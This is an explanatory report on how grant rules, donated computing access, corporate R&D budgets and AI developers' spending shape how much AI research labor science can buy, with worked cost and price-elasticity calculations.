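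Buying tokens from some foreign companies could become harder. The proposal would bar grant money from supporting collaborations or agreements with China and several other countries, or with entities they own or control, unless a law or the head of the agency allows it. The proposal does not define "agreement", as Greenberg Traurig points out. A contract for tokens with a state-controlled Chinese provider might count. Running a published Chinese model on a university's own server seems less likely to count, because it doesn't require a contract with such a provider.

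OMB's rewrite would not change how overhead rates are negotiated, so a university with a 55% rate would still charge 55% on tokens. The AAU (2026), which represents 69 leading research universities, argues that the rewrite would still affect overhead. Universities could no longer recover part of the cost of library subscriptions through their rates, as they do now. Agencies would also prefer applicants with lower rates when proposals were otherwise equal, which would pressure universities to charge less. If they did, grants would pay less for tokens, but universities would have less money for the offices that approve and account for token purchases.

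The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) gives October 1 as OMB's target for finishing the rule. OMB missed that date because the stopgap law that funds the government blocks the rule until December 11, 2026. Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it'll continue to block the administration's planned* (2026) reported in mid-November that Congress had not yet decided whether to extend the block. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that NSF has dropped, for now, its plan to align its grant process with the proposal. If the block ends and OMB finishes the rule, universities may have little time to prepare. AAU has asked for at least a year to prepare and an exemption for grants already under way.

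### Which rules could stop AI spending

Few of these rules forbid AI spending, and most of those that do forbid only a particular form of it. A laboratory cannot spend NSF money on agents that run after the grant ends, or UKRI money on basic computers, but it can usually buy the same AI labor at another time or in another way.

Overhead and UKRI's 80% limit make a researcher-equivalent more expensive for somebody. Equipment approvals and CloudBank's application process mainly cause delays. None of these would limit AI labor for long if its price kept falling several-fold a year.

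How a university's finance staff read general rules largely determines whether a subscription counts as a prepayment and whether AI use is charged to grants or treated as overhead. If they ban subscriptions but allow metered tokens, as Iowa does, the price changes for some users. Refusing both can do much more damage, because the grant then cannot buy AI labor at all. An agency could prevent this with little effort by stating in writing that metered tokens for a funded project are an allowable direct cost. Universities would still have to keep records and check that each project had used the tokens it paid for, but they would no longer risk having to refund the money just because they had bought tokens.

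## Can shared computing and donated access get around the budget?

Researchers who use AI paid for by someone else do not have to fit it into a grant or pay overhead on it. Governments give scientists time on public computers, and AI companies give some of them free accounts. On generous assumptions, five of the best-known schemes are together worth about $6 billion a year, and most of that pays for things other than AI labor. By comparison, one percent of the world's R&D spending is $38 billion. Free access can help a laboratory that has no money for tokens, but it is too small and too tightly rationed to replace a budget.

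### The Genesis Mission

The largest scheme is the Genesis Mission, the US government's effort to use AI for science. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, when it had no defined budget, according to Scientific American. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) adds up commitments from more than 15 agencies. Five billion dollars would be 2.6% of a year's federal R&D commitments, but the White House does not say how many years the money covers.

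Most of the money is probably not new. The White House does not divide the total into new and redirected funds, but it counts datasets and research facilities as well as awards, and it describes the data and computing power as "resources that already exist" in government. For example, the Interior Department will contribute its ongoing data collection on minerals and water, which *Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission* (Department of the Interior, 2026) credits to long-standing bureaus such as the US Geological Survey. *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* (Dahlkamp, 2026) describes the initiative as part of a wider push to steer federal science funding toward AI. The $150 million that Congress gave the Energy Department in July 2025 for AI models for science was clearly new, but it is a much smaller sum.

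Redirected money can buy as much AI labor as new money can, but some other research then gets less.

Only a small part of the $5 billion seems likely to pay for AI research labor. The White House lists 18 scientific challenges and mentions agents in its descriptions of two, designing weapons components and analyzing 150 petabytes of space data. Other projects will train models on cancer data, build simulations of the power grid, or equip laboratories with robots, and some will surely use agents too. If a tenth of the $5 billion went to running agents, it would buy 5,000 researcher-equivalents for a year at $100,000 each, or 500,000 at $1,000.

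Few applicants get this support. The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* reports that agencies funded 278 projects out of more than 5,000 applications, a success rate below 6%. That is less than half the rate for NIH research projects in fiscal year 2025. Skinner (2026) reports for SSTI that the 278 awards share up to $5 billion, or up to $18 million each on average. But the White House total also includes contributions from other agencies, so the average is probably lower.

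### Public computers in the United States, Britain and Europe

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a National Science Foundation program, is meant to serve a wider range of US researchers. It connects them with supercomputers, datasets, software and training. In late 2025 it was still a pilot, and AAU was urging Congress to fund it at the $440 million a year that a government task force had recommended. That would be about 5% of NSF's R&D budget.

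The pilot has depended heavily on gifts from companies, which at first were mostly computing power, with little access to finished models. When it began in 2024, the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, while OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety and related topics. A scientist could more easily get chips to train a model than a large supply of tokens from a finished one.

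Britain's science ministry, DSIT, published an AI for Science Strategy in November 2025 with up to £137 million of funding, roughly 0.2% of what the country spends on R&D in a year. The government had set research budgets for several years that June, so the strategy probably allocates money that was already in them. British universities welcomed the strategy in a 2026 joint statement, calling AI in science "a profound opportunity".

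The country's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Europe's largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 of the same type. The European Union and Germany split its cost of roughly €500 million, and they committed the money years before agents could do much research. Assuming an hour on one of these chips is worth $2, JUPITER running all year would provide $420 million of computing and Isambard-AI about $95 million. Researchers apply for time on both and generally do not pay for it.

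These machines can run trained models as well as train new ones, but time spent on agents is not available for climate simulations or other work scientists already do on them. A tenth of JUPITER's time would be worth $42 million, enough for 420 researcher-equivalents at $100,000 each, or 42,000 at $1,000.

Public computers also limit which models a scientist can use. Anyone can install an open-weight model, but running GPT or Claude on a public machine requires the developer's agreement. OpenAI agreed to this in 2025 for Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Most supercomputers run jobs from a queue, which suits a simulation with a definite end better than an agent that may need a model at any hour. A computing center can solve this by keeping a shared model running, as Argonne National Laboratory does with several open-weight models.

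### Free accounts from AI companies

The biggest donation of access to frontier models comes from OpenAI. Its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* announces free accounts for 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers, beginning with 10,000 in the summer of 2026. Each successful applicant can invite four collaborators from the same institution. These collaborators count toward the 100,000, so the program may reach as few as 20,000 research groups.

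Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that the free access lasts through 2027. But OpenAI says it will expand to 100,000 researchers through 2027, so some may not get accounts until the offer is nearly over.

The accounts include OpenAI's best models at launch and its coding agent, Codex, with "higher usage limits". OpenAI does not publish the limits, so an account's value has to be estimated from prices. OpenAI has charged $200 a month for its Pro plan. At that price, an account is worth $2,400 a year, or $3,400 if it runs for the 17 months from August 2026 to the end of 2027.

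OpenAI's budget for outside science suggests a similar figure. The program is part of a commitment of more than $250 million, and $50 million of that goes to a separate initiative for research institutions. Dividing the remaining $200 million by 100,000 gives $2,000 per account, enough for ten months at $200 a month. That is plausible if accounts open gradually, though the $200 million also has to cover OpenAI's work on the Genesis Mission.

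A free account is worth $2,400 a year, or about 0.4% of the average NIH grant to an outside institution in fiscal year 2026, which was about $620,000. A full group of five gets $12,000 a year. These amounts are small compared with research budgets, but the total is large compared with what universities have been spending on software. 100,000 accounts come to $240 million a year, nearly as much as the $249 million that US universities spent on software for research in 2024.

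A heavy user might get tokens worth several times the subscription price, so these figures could be too low. Even corrected figures would be far below the cost of intensive use. At the median OpenAI researcher's rate of use, $2,400 would last four days at most.

Most scientists do not use AI that intensively. OpenAI reports that about 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, sending 8.4 million messages, or about 6.5 each. Even among the top fifth of users in each field, only about 7% of requests are for tasks that would take a person four hours or more. A free account may give such people everything they currently want, but it would not let them run a team of agents all day, as the larger forecasts of AI research labor assume.

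Other companies usually offer credits for metered use. In 2025, Anthropic began giving selected scientists up to $20,000 in credits over six months. That would pay for about 12 hours of work by the agents that attacked the HAWK signature scheme. Google has offered academics up to $5,000 in cloud credits, and in 2024 its charitable arm, Google.org, announced a $20 million fund for scientists using AI. The fund gives cash, which recipients can spend on whichever model suits their work.

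Google has also started working with Jisc, which runs shared digital services for British universities. Research Information's *Jisc and Google launch two-year partnership to accelerate AI adoption* (2026) describes the partnership's focus as digital skills, governance and fair access, so it may do more to teach people to use AI than to increase how much they can use.

### What a quota cannot do

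The table sets out the five schemes behind the $6 billion estimate.

| Scheme | Value ($ million a year) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | 5,000 | Agencies spend the whole sum in one year |
| NAIRR | 440 | Congress pays what the task force recommended |
| JUPITER | 420 | Every chip is busy all year, at $2 an hour |
| OpenAI's free accounts | 240 | All 100,000 accounts are open, at $200 a month |
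| Isambard-AI | 95 | Every chip is busy all year, at $2 an hour |

If all of it bought AI labor, it would pay for 62,000 researcher-equivalents at $100,000 each, or 6.2 million at $1,000 each. At the lower price, though, a funder could also buy the same number with a sixth of 1% of the world's R&D budget.

Access by quota also responds differently when AI gets cheaper. With free access added, the number of researcher-equivalents a laboratory has is

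N = sB/c + G

where G is the amount of labor it gets without paying. Suppose a laboratory spends $10,000 a year on AI labor at $10,000 per researcher-equivalent, and also has a free account worth $2,400. It has 1.24 researcher-equivalents. If the price falls tenfold, its own $10,000 buys ten. The free account still supplies 0.24 if the provider caps the amount of work, or 2.4 if it keeps the dollar value of the account constant. The provider makes that choice, and the laboratory cannot change it by cutting something else.

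Once the laboratory reaches its limit, free access does nothing to lower the price of more labor. A scientist who needs another hundred agent runs before a deadline pays the full rate for them, exactly as if the free account did not exist. (Paying customers face limits as well, especially when computing is scarce, but they can usually get more by paying more or switching providers.)

Applying for shared computing or donated access adds a delay. A scientist who waits three months for supercomputer time loses much of the advantage of AI labor, which can start in a minute. According to a meeting report from NSERC, a Canadian research funder, much of the everyday work of science is becoming "rentable by the hour", while universities and funders still work in cycles of several years.

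Rationing at least lets reviewers give AI access to a small laboratory with an excellent idea but no money, which a market would not do. OpenAI's rules, however, admit only universities with a high level of research activity, so many of the institutions with the smallest research budgets would probably not qualify.

Aspen Institute's *Building the Future of Science* (2026), a set of recommendations based on discussions with 47 experts, notes that universities must also decide how to divide limited AI resources among their own researchers and fields. A physicist running agents on a well-defined calculation might use a hundred times as many tokens as a historian, so equal allowances would leave the physicist short and much of the historian's share unused.

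### If the price changes

Providers may withdraw free access or begin charging for it. Carrigan argues in *How will universities ration internal access to LLMs?* that AI companies are selling access at a loss and that the subsidy is likely to end soon. He points to deals in which OpenAI and Anthropic supplied US federal agencies for $1 each. He expects companies to switch from per-user to usage-based pricing as contracts expire. Universities could then drop AI services, run open-weight models together, or ration use internally and perhaps bill departments for it.

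One objection is that AI keeps getting cheaper. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*, argues that lower running costs let OpenAI afford its gift. Carrigan replies that developers also keep building larger, more expensive models and must recover that investment from users even if the cost per token falls.

The disagreement matters less to a scientist who is content with today's models. If the price of a given ability falls tenfold a year, use that costs $2,400 a year in August 2026 would cost about $90 a year by the end of 2027. If the price falls threefold a year, it would cost about $500. Paying for lost free access would be a minor expense in either case. Carrigan's warning applies mainly to researchers who want the newest model or who greatly increase their use while it is free.

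British universities have already faced sharp price rises when renewing software contracts. UCISA (2024), the association of their technology departments, attributed the rises to suppliers that had invested heavily in generative AI and were changing how they charged for existing services. Universities had to pay toward AI development whether or not they wanted the AI.

In October 2026, education and research bodies in Britain issued a joint statement on AI. They want AI companies to be more open about costs and governance, and they want to adapt as the technology changes without disruption or extra fees, according to Times Higher Education's *Universities push for AI firms to be more transparent on costs* (2026). Wonkhe's *Jisc explains procuring AI the sensible way* (2026) says universities are being encouraged to buy AI as they would buy anything else.

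A similar appeal to software companies in 2024 had modest results. In *A sector call to software suppliers for collaboration*, Arnold, Jisc's finance chief, writes that universities found the appeal useful in negotiations, but that progress was uneven and costs had become harder to predict. Jisc's purchasing agreements saved members £7.5 million in 2024/25, £1 million more than the year before, but Arnold does not attribute the increase to the appeal.

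Universities might get further by bargaining together. NWUPC's *Jisc and UKUPC collaboration on software procurement* sets out a plan to do more of this, directly with software makers where possible. But a group of buyers has little leverage if it considers only one seller acceptable. D3 Tenders, a site that collects procurement notices, lists a contract for OpenAI to supply British education institutions from October 2026 to March 2029. The buyer awarded it without competition, on the grounds that other companies' services would be materially different. The contract is worth $7.56 million before tax, enough for about 1,260 people at $200 a month for the length of the contract.

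A free offer can create this kind of dependence. Smith (2026), in *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don’t Need AI Lock-In*, warns that changing AI vendors means unwinding an entire ecosystem. A laboratory that has spent a year building its data analysis around one company's agents may pay a high price rather than rebuild it.

The end of 2027 is also awkwardly close for anyone writing a grant application now. A proposal for NIH's May 2027 review round is unlikely to be funded before late that year. A scientist who leaves tokens out of her budget because they are free now may lose her free account just as the project begins.

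### Learning before paying

The best argument for accepting donated access is that a laboratory can find out what AI labor is worth to it before spending its own money. It can give agents 20 tasks that it knows the cost of having people do, count how many the agents complete, and add up the time people spend checking the work. If it learns that agents clean its data well but fail at designing its experiments, it can write a much better budget for the next grant.

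A university with many such trials under way can find out which departments would use metered tokens and train its grants office on small bills before large ones arrive. OpenAI's program includes training and access to specialists, which may be more useful than the tokens to a group that has never used agents.

The company that donates access also learns from it. A post on Oxford Law Blogs argues that AI companies should be paying universities, because universities give them a valuable testbed and the benefit of a university's reputation. The post is about university-wide licenses, but OpenAI also expects that feedback from its free users will make its models more valuable to researchers. A university could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a guaranteed price after 2027 or a year's notice before access ends.

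A laboratory will learn little from a free account about buying AI labor on a large scale. In METR's speedrun tests, the better agents fell behind people as spending rose, and a laboratory might never see this on an account with a usage limit. Before committing $100,000, it would need to spend perhaps $5,000 of its own on longer runs, ideally with models from two companies so that it also learns how hard switching would be.

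## Can companies spend more freely than public funders?

A company can buy AI labor without a vote from Congress or a ruling from a grants office. Its managers can cancel a project and start paying for tokens the same month. They have less control over the total research budget, which depends on sales and on what investors will accept. AI developers are an exception for now, because their investors and lenders have let research spending more than double in a year.

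### How companies set the total

Many companies plan R&D as a share of sales. A firm with $50 billion in annual sales that spends 20% of that on R&D has a research budget of $10 billion. If it expects sales to grow 5%, it will usually plan to spend about $10.5 billion the next year. A steady share makes profits easier to predict, and investors can compare it with the share at competing firms.

The share of revenue that companies spend on R&D varies widely even within one industry. IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug companies, finds that in 2025 it was 5.9% at Teva, a maker of generic drugs, and about 41% at Regeneron. Moderna spent more on R&D than it earned in revenue. The share can also change over time. The Congressional Budget Office found that the drug industry spent about a quarter of its revenue on R&D in 2019, almost twice the share in 2000. But because that increase took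 19 years, research budgets grew less than 4% a year faster than sales.

Sudden increases are harder, because US accounting rules generally make a company subtract R&D from its profit in the year it spends the money. Suppose the firm with $50 billion of sales has an operating profit of $15 billion. If it buys $500 million of AI labor on top of its normal budget, its profit falls by 3.3%. The purchase might eventually earn back many times its cost, but investors see the cost first. If the firm takes the $500 million from its other research instead, this year's profit stays the same.

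Company managers can move money within their total budget much more freely than NIH can. They do not have to divide it among institutes as Congress directs, pay overhead on each bill, or show that a chatbot subscription benefited a particular project. Many firms also revise their budgets every quarter.

Even so, large changes can take more than a year, because companies have old commitments too. Johnson & Johnson's research spending fell by nearly 15% in 2025. BioSpace's *Pharma R&D Spend Drops 3.6% as Pipeline Prioritizations Take Shape* traces much of that fall to the company's 2023 decision to drop several programs, including vaccines. It finished winding them down in 2024. That was faster than NIH, which might need nearly three years to move 10% of its budget to AI, but not enormously faster.

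### What drug companies spend

Sixteen of the largest drug companies spent $159.1 billion on R&D in 2025, according to BioSpace, down from $165 billion the year before. That is more than three times NIH's budget. BioSpace reports the steepest fall at AbbVie, at 29%, but AbbVie's 2024 total included a multibillion-dollar write-off of a failed schizophrenia drug, so its laboratories did not lose anything like 29% of their money. IntuitionLabs gives these figures for five of the biggest spenders:

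| Company | R&D in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Merck & Co. | $15.8 billion |
| Johnson & Johnson | $14.7 billion |
| AstraZeneca | $14.2 billion |
| Eli Lilly | $13.3 billion |
| Roche | CHF 12.2 billion (roughly $15 billion) |

Part of this money pays for discovery, in which scientists choose a target in the body, design molecules that act on it, and test them in cells and animals. Most of the rest pays for clinical trials in people. Companies rarely publish the split. Joseph DiMasi and two other economists estimated in 2016 that an approved drug costs an average of $1.4 billion before financing costs, including the cost of failures. About 31% of that was spent before trials in people. Surveys by PhRMA, the US industry's trade group, have found a lower early share, about a sixth of R&D spending.

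The AI computing that drug companies have announced is small compared with either part. In October 2025, Lilly said it was building a supercomputer with 1,016 of Nvidia's newest chips. If an hour on one chip is worth $4 and all of them run all year, the machine provides about $36 million of computing a year, or 0.3% of Lilly's research budget. In January 2026, Lilly and Nvidia said they would invest up to $1 billion over five years in a joint laboratory. Even if Lilly paid the whole amount, $200 million a year would be 1.5% of its research budget, and that money also covers staff and equipment.

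Lilly intends to use the supercomputer largely to train models on its own experimental data, which makes it closer to a laboratory instrument than to AI labor. Drug companies also buy tokens and software without announcing it, so their total AI spending is certainly higher than these figures.

### Moving a fifth of discovery money

Suppose a drug company spends $10 billion a year on R&D, including $2.5 billion on discovery, and moves $500 million of the discovery money to AI labor. If half of the original discovery budget paid for staff, at the US business average of $242,000 per person including stock, the company started with about 5,200 people in discovery.

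| Price of a researcher-equivalent | Number bought | Compared with the original discovery staff |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5,000 | about the same |
| $10,000 | 50,000 | about 10 times |
| $1,000 | 500,000 | about 100 times |

The company could make this change within a year, but it would have to cut other spending to fund it. If the money all came from pay, about 2,100 people, or 40% of the discovery staff, would lose their jobs. To keep them, the company would have to cut laboratory work while its agents were identifying more molecules to test.

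Trials would still cost $7.5 billion, or 75% of the budget. Every new drug must go through them, so a company that finds twice as many promising molecules cannot sell twice as many drugs unless it also pays for twice as many trials. Even if AI did all the discovery work for free and the company moved the remaining $2.5 billion into trials, it could run only a third more of them.

Agents could help more by finding better molecules than by finding more of them. Suppose 100 drugs enter early trials at $60 million each, 20 go on to late trials at $250 million each, and 12 reach the market. (These round numbers are close to the averages in DiMasi's study.) The trials cost $11 billion in total, or $917 million per successful drug. Now suppose better molecules mean that 30 drugs go on to late trials and 18 reach the market. That is 50% more successful drugs, but the trials cost $13.5 billion because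 more drugs reach the expensive late stage. Each successful drug now costs $750 million, so a fixed trial budget produces only 22% more of them.

AI might save more money in trials. Companies pay people to design trials, choose hospitals, check data and write applications to regulators, and agents can do some of this work. If agents cut the cost of trials by 10%, the company would save $750 million, more than it spent on AI labor for discovery. But much of the trial budget goes to hospitals for treating and monitoring patients. Cheaper tokens would not reduce that cost or shorten the years it takes to see whether a treatment works.

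The company could not keep raising its AI spending at the rate the 25-fold forecast requires. Spending of $500 million that grew 2.5-fold a year would reach $1.25 billion in the second year and $3.1 billion in the third, more than the whole discovery budget. Sales growth of 5% would add only about $500 million a year to R&D, and the drugs that agents helped discover would probably not bring in revenue until the late 2030s.

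### When software firms bought freely

Software companies have gone furthest in buying AI labor with few limits. In the spring of 2026, some encouraged "tokenmaxxing", which means using as many tokens as possible. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded token use. It also quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes its money selling the chips that run AI models, as saying that something is wrong if a $500,000 engineer isn't using $250,000 of tokens. US companies spend half of their R&D money on wages and benefits, so applying Huang's ratio to all R&D staff would cost up to a quarter of their R&D budgets.

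Two reports from April became the standard examples of what this costs. Landymore cites an Axios interview in which Nvidia's Bryan Catanzaro said his team's computing costs far exceeded its pay, and a report in The Information that Uber had used up its yearly AI budget.

*From Replacement to Orchestration* (Boussaid, Heemskerk and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how companies should organize research with AI agents, says that Catanzaro reported computing costs "in agentic workflows" above the cost of personnel. But the words Axios quoted do not mention agents, and the costs may include his team's experiments, so his statement is weak evidence that AI labor costs more than people do.

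Uber's case is clearly about agents, because its engineers spent the money on Claude Code. Spending a year's budget by the end of April means spending at least three times as fast as planned, but this shows only that the plan was too low. The engineers may have been getting excellent value. Uber also spent about $3 billion on R&D in 2024, so even a large overrun on tokens might have been a small part of its research budget.

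Most companies were spending far less per person than these stories suggest. R&D World, citing the software analytics company Jellyfish, puts spending on Claude Code at $252 a month per developer. That is about $3,000 a year, or 1.5% of what US companies pay in wages and benefits for an R&D employee. A few heavy users spend far more, and Landymore mentions individual bills above $150,000 a month.

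Managers worried more about how fast token costs were growing than about how high they were. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, told O'Brien that her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. In her example, a company pays $200 a month for each of its 20,000 developers, or $48 million a year, and no manager had planned for that expense. If costs doubled every two months, they would grow 64-fold in a year, from $200 to $12,800 a month per developer. Within about another month, they would exceed the average R&D employee's monthly wages and benefits.

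By summer, companies had begun to set limits. O'Brien describes several approaches. Some firms stopped rewarding heavy use. Others looked for software that sends easy requests to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models, since many employees had been using a top model even to write email. Chinese open-weight models also let firms keep using large numbers of tokens for less money.

These limits seem to have slowed the growth in spending without stopping it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, to $17 billion. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still multiply by 4.7 in a year. Anthropic's revenue is only a rough guide to software companies' spending, because it also has customers outside software and its sales depend on how well it competes with OpenAI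 and others.

Prices were falling at the same time. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) cites data from Ramp, a business payments company, showing that the effective price firms pay for tokens fell 41% between March and early September. At that rate, the price would fall about 2.9-fold in a year, much less than the tenfold yearly fall in the forecast. But the two are hard to compare, because a firm that switches to a better model may pay more per token and still pay less for the same work.

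### Would laboratories have the same experience?

Token bills would be about as hard to predict in science as they are in companies, and a university would find that harder to deal with. Uber could decide to spend more when its AI budget ran out, but a laboratory with a fixed grant could not.

The value of the work is less likely to carry over from programming to chemistry. Programmers can often tell within minutes whether code works by running it, but a chemist has to make a molecule before testing it. Suppose an agent uses $10,000 of tokens to propose 1,000 molecules, and making and testing each one costs $3,000. Testing them all would cost $3 million, nearly all of the total, which a limit on token spending alone would not control. The laboratory would therefore care far more about how good the suggestions were than about the token bill.

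Bad work is also harder to catch in science than in software. Boussaid and colleagues cite an analysis of 211 million lines of code by GitClear, a company that measures programmers' output. It found that reversals and rewrites of new code within two weeks rose 39% in projects that used AI heavily. But a misleading result in biology can go unnoticed for years while other projects build on it.

As a remedy, they propose giving each agent a fixed allowance of money, computing, time and data access, and requiring a person to step in when it runs out. Marc Heemskerk, who runs the innovation office at the chip-equipment maker ASML, expects agents to test millions of hypotheses in parallel, leaving people to validate the results. ASML has about 15,000 people in R&D, so this could matter a great deal there. But the paper doesn't show that the allowance would work. The proposal rests mainly on four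 interviews from 2025, before the token overruns, and three of the four interviewees, including Heemskerk, co-wrote the paper.

### What AI developers spend on research

AI developers have research budgets that few public agencies can match. OpenAI's R&D spending rose from $7.8 billion in 2024 to $19.2 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot, a technology news site. In both years it exceeded the company's revenue. The 2025 figure is more than any US agency commits to R&D apart from the defense and health departments. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on R&D in the first half of 2026. R&D World finds that this was more than Merck, Lilly or Johnson & Johnson spent on continuing research in the same months.

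OpenAI's increase was about 2.5-fold, which matches the yearly growth that spending on AI labor would need under the 25-fold forecast. No drug company or public funder is close to that. Most of OpenAI's research money seems to go to computing, since $10.6 billion of its 2025 R&D spending went to Microsoft, a major supplier of its computers.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate how three developers divided their research computing. They took spending by the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai from the companies' Hong Kong IPO documents, and used an earlier estimate for OpenAI. They then estimated what it cost to train the models each company released. The table adds a figure for Anthropic from Epoch AI, based on press reports.

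| Developer | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final training of released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 10% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | – |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 23% |

The rest went to experiments, producing training data, and models the companies never released. These shares are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about the cost of one video model, and falls to about 12% if training for that model's whole family is excluded. But at all three companies Denain and Wu have data on, most of the money went to finding out what works. AI agents could do much of the thinking involved, though the experiments would still need chips.

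Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, including computing for customers, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. It also reports that OpenAI used about half of its computing for research in 2025. If half still goes to research, OpenAI's research computing will cost about $25 billion in 2026, three times NSF's R&D budget.

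### How much of it is AI labor?

None of these estimates separates agents doing research from the experiments they run. OpenAI's figures on its own staff allow a rough calculation. Its median researcher uses over $600 of tokens a day and its 90th-percentile researcher over $7,000, so the average must be at least $940, even if the lower half used nothing. Over 250 working days, that minimum comes to $235,000 per researcher, almost the same as the average cost of an R&D employee at a US company.

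For every 1,000 researchers, AI labor would then cost at least $235 million a year, or about 1% of $25 billion. The true share could be several times higher, because the heaviest users may spend far more than $7,000 a day and OpenAI has more than 1,000 people in research, but running its own models costs OpenAI less than the list price. At the minimum cost, agents were a small part of its research computing in August. But Epoch AI found that this use had been doubling roughly every month, and seven more doublings would raise the cost from $235 million to $30 billion a year.

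OpenAI can also redirect its computing quickly. In August, it restricted work on its Astra models after finding signs that they might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that the number of chips assigned to one kind of Astra training fell by 59% in the following week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity that week. A public funder would need years to move that large a share of its money from one kind of research to another.

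### Where the developers' money comes from

Sales pay for a growing part of this research. Epoch AI estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. A developer whose sales grow this fast can raise its research budget several-fold in a year while spending the same share of sales on research, whereas a drug company growing at 5% could raise its budget by only 5%.

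Investors and lenders have also been willing to put up money before a company has the sales to cover it. In November 2025, Anthropic announced $50 billion of computing infrastructure when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI has traced nearly $50 billion of borrowing for the project, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped. A year later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out a plan to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, more than NIH's budget for the year.

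In return, investors expect profits, and the developers have made spending commitments that will be hard to get out of. Nolan reports that Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It will still owe that money if sales disappoint. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, which it blamed mainly on computing bought under short contracts at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts.

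AI developers also use the same chips for research and for serving customers. When computing is scarce, running its own agents leaves Anthropic with less computing time to sell. A developer may therefore cut back on AI research labor even when it has plenty of cash.

### Little of it reaches other sciences

Almost all of this money pays for research on AI itself. Denain and Wu describe only uses that are steps in developing models, and developers do not publish a separate total for biology, chemistry or physics. OpenAI has committed more than $250 million to outside science over more than one year. Even if it spent $250 million in a single year, that would be about 1% of the estimated $25 billion for its research computing in 2026. Small sums can still achieve a lot. Anthropic's attack on the HAWK signature scheme, for example, cost only about $100,000.

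Researchers in other sciences gain indirectly when the developers' research makes models better or cheaper, but they also compete with the developers for computing. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, which left much of it for others to rent. The developers' share may rise as their budgets grow, and a drug company or university that needs chips at short notice could then face the same high prices that pushed Anthropic into a loss.

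## Does cheaper research labor raise research spending or replace it?

When the price of something falls, people usually buy more of it, but they may still spend less on it in total. Whether they do depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by 1%. This number is normally negative, because a higher price means fewer sales, but economists often drop the minus sign. A price cut raises total spending if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1.

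If the elasticity, ε, is the same at every price and the price falls to a fraction p of its old level, total spending is multiplied by p^(1−ε). Suppose a laboratory buys ten researcher-equivalents a year at $10,000 each, and the price then falls 90%, to $1,000.

| Elasticity (ε) | Researcher-equivalents bought | Total spending | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | $32,000 | 32% |
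| 1 | 100 | $100,000 | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 316 | $316,000 | 3.2 times |

If the elasticity is 0.5, the laboratory's AI bill falls by two thirds, so its budget limits it less than before the price cut. If the elasticity is 1.5, the bill triples, and the laboratory may run out of money even though AI is much cheaper.

If the price of AI labor falls tenfold a year and nothing else changes, the forecast 25-fold growth in AI research effort requires a price elasticity of demand of about 1.4 (ln 25 / ln 10). If the price falls 15-fold, 1.2 is enough. Better models could also raise demand at any given price, so the forecast could come true with a lower elasticity.

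### AI labor, people and research as a whole

A company can spend more on AI while spending less on research overall. If it replaces $1 million of research staff with $300,000 of AI agents and keeps the difference, its total research spending falls by $700,000.

A funder can also spend more on research but less on labor. Suppose AI does all of a funder's research labor, and this labor gets slightly cheaper. The funder may use more labor in place of other inputs, as the elasticity of substitution, σ, describes. It may also do more research, because each unit of research now costs less. If η is the price elasticity of demand for research as a whole and a is labor's share of costs, the price elasticity of demand for labor is

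ε = (1 − a)σ + aη

Labor makes up about 66% of research costs at US companies. If σ is 0.5, a fall in the price of labor raises their spending on it only when η is above about 1.3. At universities, where wages are 44% of costs, η would have to be above 1.6.

When σ is below 1, labor's share of costs shrinks as labor gets cheaper, so large price cuts raise that threshold further. The next table assumes a starting budget of $10 million, half of it spent on labor, a 90% drop in the price of labor, and a σ of 0.5.

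| Elasticity of demand for research (η) | Total spending ($ million) | Labor ($ million) | Other inputs ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| 1.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 | 11.5 |

In the last row, the funder spends 50% more on research, but its labor bill still falls by more than a quarter. For the labor bill to grow, η would have to be about 1.9.

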